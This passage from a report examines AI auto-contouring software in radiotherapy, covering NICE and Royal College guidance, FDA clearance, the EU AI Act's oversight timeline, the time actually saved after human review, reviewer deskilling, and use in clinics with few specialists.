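The permission was provisional, and NICE asked for more evidence within three years, including on contouring errors and on the time saved after accounting for review and editing. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring* makes the companies that develop the products responsible for collecting this evidence, although they have little commercial reason to find out how often reviewers miss their software's mistakes. In May 2026, NICE listed the guidance under a new number,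 HTG695, but kept its 2023 date. The three years ended in September 2026.

NICE considered the risk from reviewed contours low because neither the studies nor its experts had reported any adverse events. This is weak evidence, since the national incident codes do not show whether software drew a contour. The assessment also left out adaptive radiotherapy, where reviewers have the least time. Lovell, Robinson and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning*, explain that experts wanted adaptive systems evaluated separately.

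The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 apply whichever product a department uses. The Royal College of Radiologists says that contouring software does not change the roles the regulations define. A person who approves an automatic contour is still an operator, and Mackay and colleagues add that this person is operating a medical device.

The College's guidance is less clear about who has final responsibility. The College makes the professional who approves the contours "ultimately responsible", and allows this to be a dosimetrist or radiographer, but it also wants the clinical oncologist to take ultimate responsibility for every automatic contour. If a dosimetrist approves a bowel contour that omits a loop, the guidance makes both the dosimetrist and the oncologist ultimately responsible. The department has to specify beforehand, in its written procedure, who is responsible,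 as the Radiotherapy Board advises for contours in general.

The College's requirements on review time go further than NICE's. It wants reviewers to have dedicated time in their job plans (their agreed weekly timetables), to spend longer on cases where the software is known to perform badly, and to check every structure on every slice from three directions. But it does not estimate how long this takes, so a department could allow either five or 30 minutes per patient and believe it was following the guidance.

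### American clearance and joint guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears contouring products mainly through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA clears these tools as aids, meaning the software drafts the contours and a trained clinician reviews them. The Radiation Planning Assistant, the Houston system from the earlier experiments, also has this clearance, according to Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues (2026) in *Global spotlight editorial*. Clearance covers the product and its intended use, but does not specify how long the clinician should spend on the review or how a hospital should test whether the review works.

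ESTRO and the AAPM, the European and American professional societies, published a joint guideline in 2024 on developing, validating and reporting AI models for radiotherapy. Bakhtiari (2025), in *Radiation oncology at crossroads*, argues that such guidance covers the work done before a tool reaches the clinic but not what front-line staff should do when something unexpected happens.

In one of Bakhtiari's examples, a team preparing to treat a patient notices a gap between the automatic contours of the brainstem and spinal cord. Bakhtiari wants the team to pause and assess the effect of the missing piece, with a designated "physicist of the day" in charge. This is good advice once the team has seen the gap, but by then the oncologist has approved the contours and a physicist has checked the plan. The example also shows how late an error can be caught when nobody has defined what counts as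 an adequate review.

### The European duty, now due in 2028

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of these laws that specifically requires human oversight of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must enable users to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

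The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the company and the authorities.

These duties do not yet apply to contouring software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them by a year for AI in medical devices. As of December 2026, the dates are:

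| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Hospitals have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, which the 2026 law weakened from ensuring it to supporting it |
| 2 August 2028 | The oversight duties begin for high-risk AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Products already on the market before August 2028 are otherwise exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old contouring product without becoming subject to the oversight duties. It is less clear whether a manufacturer makes a significant design change when it replaces some of the contouring models, as in the 2025 upgrade that Barati and colleagues tested.

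The rules may change again before they apply. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that certify medical devices, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. But the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's article *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Council of the European Union reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

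Even when the duties apply, they will not specify how much review is needed. Oversight has to be "commensurate" with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the hospital is free to organise its own staff. The law doesn't define "necessary support", which could include enough time. The Act has no rule for tumour contours like the one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, that rule requires two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

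The duty to make users aware of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the duty would be to enforce and finds that the Act's focus on companies does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The hazard tests described earlier support this criticism, because a warning about automation bias would not have changed the long PDF or the approval step that physicists treated as a formality.

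### How much time the software saves

Published estimates of the time saved vary so widely that they could support very different staffing plans. The studies that NICE considered reported savings of 3 to 80 minutes per plan, but some did not count the time spent on review and editing. NICE's clinical experts expected savings of 10 to 30 minutes.

The Society of Radiographers' *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* gives NICE's calculation for 75,000 plans, compared with about 134,000 courses of radiotherapy in England in a year. Saving 3 minutes per plan would save 3,750 hours, and saving 42 minutes would save 52,500 hours. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, that is equivalent to about 2 to 33 posts for the whole country. The article adds that the workforce still needs to grow.

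The savings also have to cover the price of the software, which was £4 to £50 per plan. If a radiographer who costs £65 an hour does the contouring, the cheapest product breaks even by saving about 4 minutes and the most expensive by saving about 47. The experts estimated a saving of 10 to 30 minutes, so the most expensive product would lose money unless it saved the time of someone more highly paid.

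Measurements from routine practice are rarer. Deirdre Dobson and colleagues at Guy's Cancer in London analysed 11 months of time stamps from the hospital's record system for an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026). Clinicians finished prostate contours sooner after the department introduced AI, which saved about three hours of clinician time a week, or 9% of the planning workload. For gynaecological cancers, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

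The effect on a single prostate case was modest, at 0.17 to 0.27 standard deviations. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen case with AI would be quicker than one without it only 55 to 58% of the time. Other changes in the department could also have contributed, because the study compared periods before and after the software arrived.

Dobson's team excluded tasks recorded as taking 0 minutes because staff do not always use the system's timer properly. This makes sense in a study of workload, but a department auditing the quality of its reviews should examine those tasks, since an oncologist who approved a contour without looking at it might also record 0 minutes.

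Automated tools may save patients more time than they save staff. In a 2025 briefing, the Royal College of Radiologists cites an audit in which software cut the time from planning scan to finished plan by up to nine days. Contouring a pelvis by hand takes well under an hour, so most of those days were probably spent waiting for someone to be free. Shorter waits benefit patients, because only 38% of those starting radiotherapy in 2024 did so within two months of an urgent referral, against a target of 85%. But they are weak evidence of how many hours of work the software saved.

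The software may also save time for staff who are not the bottleneck. NICE's experts explained that radiographers or trainee doctors may outline the organs, and that consultant oncologists usually review the outlines. If software produces the first draft, the radiographer or trainee saves time, but the consultant still has to do the review. The College argues for the software by citing a 15% shortfall of clinical oncologists.

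### What a full check would cost

The table below uses published times to show how the time saved depends on the depth of review. The times for drawing and editing pelvic contours come from Casati and colleagues, and the two 3-minute reviews come from the adaptive sessions in Berlin.

Nobody appears to have timed the complete check that the College describes, so its cost has to be estimated. Suppose that:

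- A department plans treatment for 1,000 men with prostate cancer a year.
- Casati's oncologists checked only the cross-sections, and the full check adds the side and front views.
- There are six structures (prostate, seminal vesicles, bladder, rectum and two femoral heads), each about 6 cm across in every direction.
- The reviewer looks at an image every 3 mm, which is 20 images per view, and spends 4 seconds on each.

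The two extra views then add 6 × 2 × 20 = 240 images, or 16 minutes per patient.

| Method | Minutes per patient | Hours per year | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw by hand | 35.5 | 592 | – |
| Quick review, as in Berlin | 6 | 100 | 492 |
| Review and edit, as in Casati's study | 19.5 | 325 | 267 |
| The same, plus extra views of everything except the femoral heads | 30.2 | 503 | 89 |
| The same, plus extra views of all six structures | 35.5 | 592 | 0 |

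With these assumptions, the full check takes up all the time saved, though the exact match is a coincidence. At 2 seconds per image, the department would still save 133 hours. The quick review is not realistic for a first plan, because the Berlin times come from daily updates to an existing plan.

The comparison counts the extra 16 minutes only for the software's contours, but hand-drawn contours can contain errors too, and NICE notes that staff should review contours before planning whichever method produced them. If hand-drawn contours received the same extra 16 minutes, the software would again save 267 hours. The saving therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the department checked contours before. A department that already checked them all thoroughly can keep most of the time saved, while one that never did would have to use that time for checks it arguably should have been making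 already.

### Can reviewers look less closely at low-risk contours?

The strongest argument for lighter review is that many contouring errors do not affect treatment. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, the study of 25 patients described earlier, suggests that organ contours for head and neck plans might not need manual correction, although its authors want a larger study to confirm this. NICE's experts added that staff learn where a product tends to go wrong and can then correct its errors faster.

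But skipping review for a whole group of organs would be risky. One of NICE's experts estimated that 90 to 95% of automatic contours in the head and neck would be accurate. If a plan has 20 structures and errors occur independently, the chance that all 20 are accurate is 36% at the higher estimate (0.95²⁰) and 12% at the lower one (0.90²⁰). Most patients would therefore have at least one inaccurate contour, though many of the errors might be harmless.

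Serious failures can also occur in structures that are usually easy. In tests by Barati and colleagues, for example, the software placed the spinal canal on the chest wall. A software upgrade can change where errors occur, so a list of low-risk organs needs retesting after each upgrade.

Varying the depth of the review seems safer than leaving anything out. A glance at the side view of every structure takes seconds and should reveal a canal in the wrong place. Reviewers can then reserve slice-by-slice checking for the targets and the organs beside them, where a few millimetres matter. For the man with prostate cancer, the table suggests that leaving out the extra views of the femoral heads would save about 5 minutes. Larger savings would require less checking of the bladder, rectum or target, and the experiments on physicians' corrections give little support for that.

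Targets also deserve the extra time because, as Buchner and colleagues note, specialists often disagree about the clinical target volume even without software.

### Do people lose the skill to review?

Concern about loss of skill is widespread. NICE's committee warned that staff could lose skills as the software is used more widely, and that they need contouring skills to review contours adequately. Stefania Pallotta, a medical physicist in Florence interviewed by Kovalchuk and colleagues, thinks some practical abilities may diminish, especially if people use the systems passively. But Pallotta sees this as a change in expertise, from making plans to supervising the systems that make them.

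None of these warnings is based on measurements of radiotherapy staff before and after they started using the software. The existing studies provide only indirect and mixed evidence. Inexperienced reviewers gained little from a checklist when the target was wrong, but experience made only a small difference in the Essen experiment. Practice at drawing may be necessary for good review but does not seem to be enough.

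NICE's experts were less worried because staff would nearly always do some editing. This may be true of current products, but as the software improves, staff will correct fewer contours and get less practice. The remaining errors might be the unusual ones that need the most skill. Editing also gives physicians limited practice if they only move the existing line part of the way, as they did in Essen.

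Trainees are most at risk because they may never learn to contour by hand. When software takes over outlining organs from radiographers and trainee doctors, they lose part of their training. The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to give trainees real cases to contour by hand, in addition to the practice it recommends for experienced staff.

This would take fairly little time. If the department in the example drew one case in ten by hand, it would lose 16 minutes on each of 100 patients, or 27 of the 267 hours it saves with ordinary editing. It could also compare these contours with the software's output to look for errors that reviewers had come to accept. To measure skill directly, it could ask staff to contour the same few test cases every year, starting before it introduces the software.

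### Where the saved time goes

The College emphasises the time saved by contouring software more in its 2025 briefing than in its 2024 guidance. In the briefing, it asks the government for £15–20 million for the software and suggests that oncologists could use the time saved for leadership, research or improving services. In the guidance, it warns that the software may not reduce contouring time at all and calls protected time for review essential. The funding requested in the briefing would cover licences, validation, monitoring and a national team of experts, but the briefing does not mention time for reviewers.

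The two positions are compatible if a department measures how much time the software still saves after a proper review and reassigns only that time. But managers may have to promise savings to buy the software. If they plan on saving 30 minutes per patient but save only 10 after careful review, oncologists will have to give up other work or review faster. The briefing also reports that some centres found no benefit, and suggests cheap tools, lack of training and poor links to other computer systems as possible reasons.

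The University of Michigan cut back its manual checks after introducing its plan-checking tool. This may have been justified, but a fall in reported errors wouldn't prove it, because fewer checks also find fewer errors. A department could instead keep review time unchanged for the first few months, plant some errors, and reduce the time only if reviewers still find them.

### Countries with few specialists

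The case for automation is strongest where there are too few people to plan treatment. In a 2019 survey cited by Jianrong Dai, a Beijing physicist interviewed by Kovalchuk and colleagues, mainland China had 4,172 physicists and dosimetrists for about 1.26 million radiotherapy patients a year, or 302 patients each. If each works 1,600 hours a year, that leaves 5.3 hours per patient, including planning, checking and all machine testing.

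At Dai's hospital, AI drafted the contours for all 11,519 patients in the previous year, and physicians then reviewed them. At 19.5 minutes each, the reviews would take 3,744 hours a year, the full-time work of two to three doctors. A large cancer hospital can probably provide that. But Dai's figures do not include how long the physicians spent or what they changed, so they are evidence that the hospital reviews every case, but not that the reviews are thorough.

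Smaller clinics may lack a reviewer with the right expertise, as well as the time for review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Radiotherapy Gap* (Mejia, Jacomina and colleagues, 2026) discusses a new version of the Radiation Planning Assistant for cervical and prostate cancer. The tool reduced planning time from days or weeks to less than two hours, and most contours and plans needed few or no edits. But specialists in gynaecological and urological cancers made those edits, and Mejia and colleagues warn that a general oncologist might not notice the same problems. Patients in poorer countries also more often have advanced disease that has spread to the lymph nodes, which is harder to contour.

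Strictly requiring a specialist to review every case could therefore do harm in such places. If the only specialist is in another city, patients may wait months or go untreated, and a good automatic plan reviewed by a generalist could well be better than that. However, the clinic might treat more patients without noticing that some of the targets are wrong. Mejia and colleagues recommend introducing the tools gradually, with clear points for evaluation. They also suggest using the time saved on planning to check patients' positions and bladder filling at the treatment machine.

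AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026), an article featuring scientists from the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests that automated planning could cut waits from weeks to days, but that hospitals would also have to deal with staff shortages, poor infrastructure and payment systems that delay treatment. For example, if a clinic's only treatment machine is fully booked, patients will still have to wait for it even if their plans are ready in two hours.

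The ARCHERY trial should provide better evidence. It has enrolled nearly 1,000 patients in several low- and middle-income countries. The trial measures time and cost, and independent international experts assess the Radiation Planning Assistant's contours and plans without knowing which clinic they came from. Laurence Court, who leads the software's development, told Kovalchuk and colleagues that users' active involvement is vital to safety. The experts' assessments will show how good the software's work is, but clinics also need to know how often their own staff would catch its mistakes. The trial's organisers could find out by giving local reviewers some of the contours that the experts rejected.
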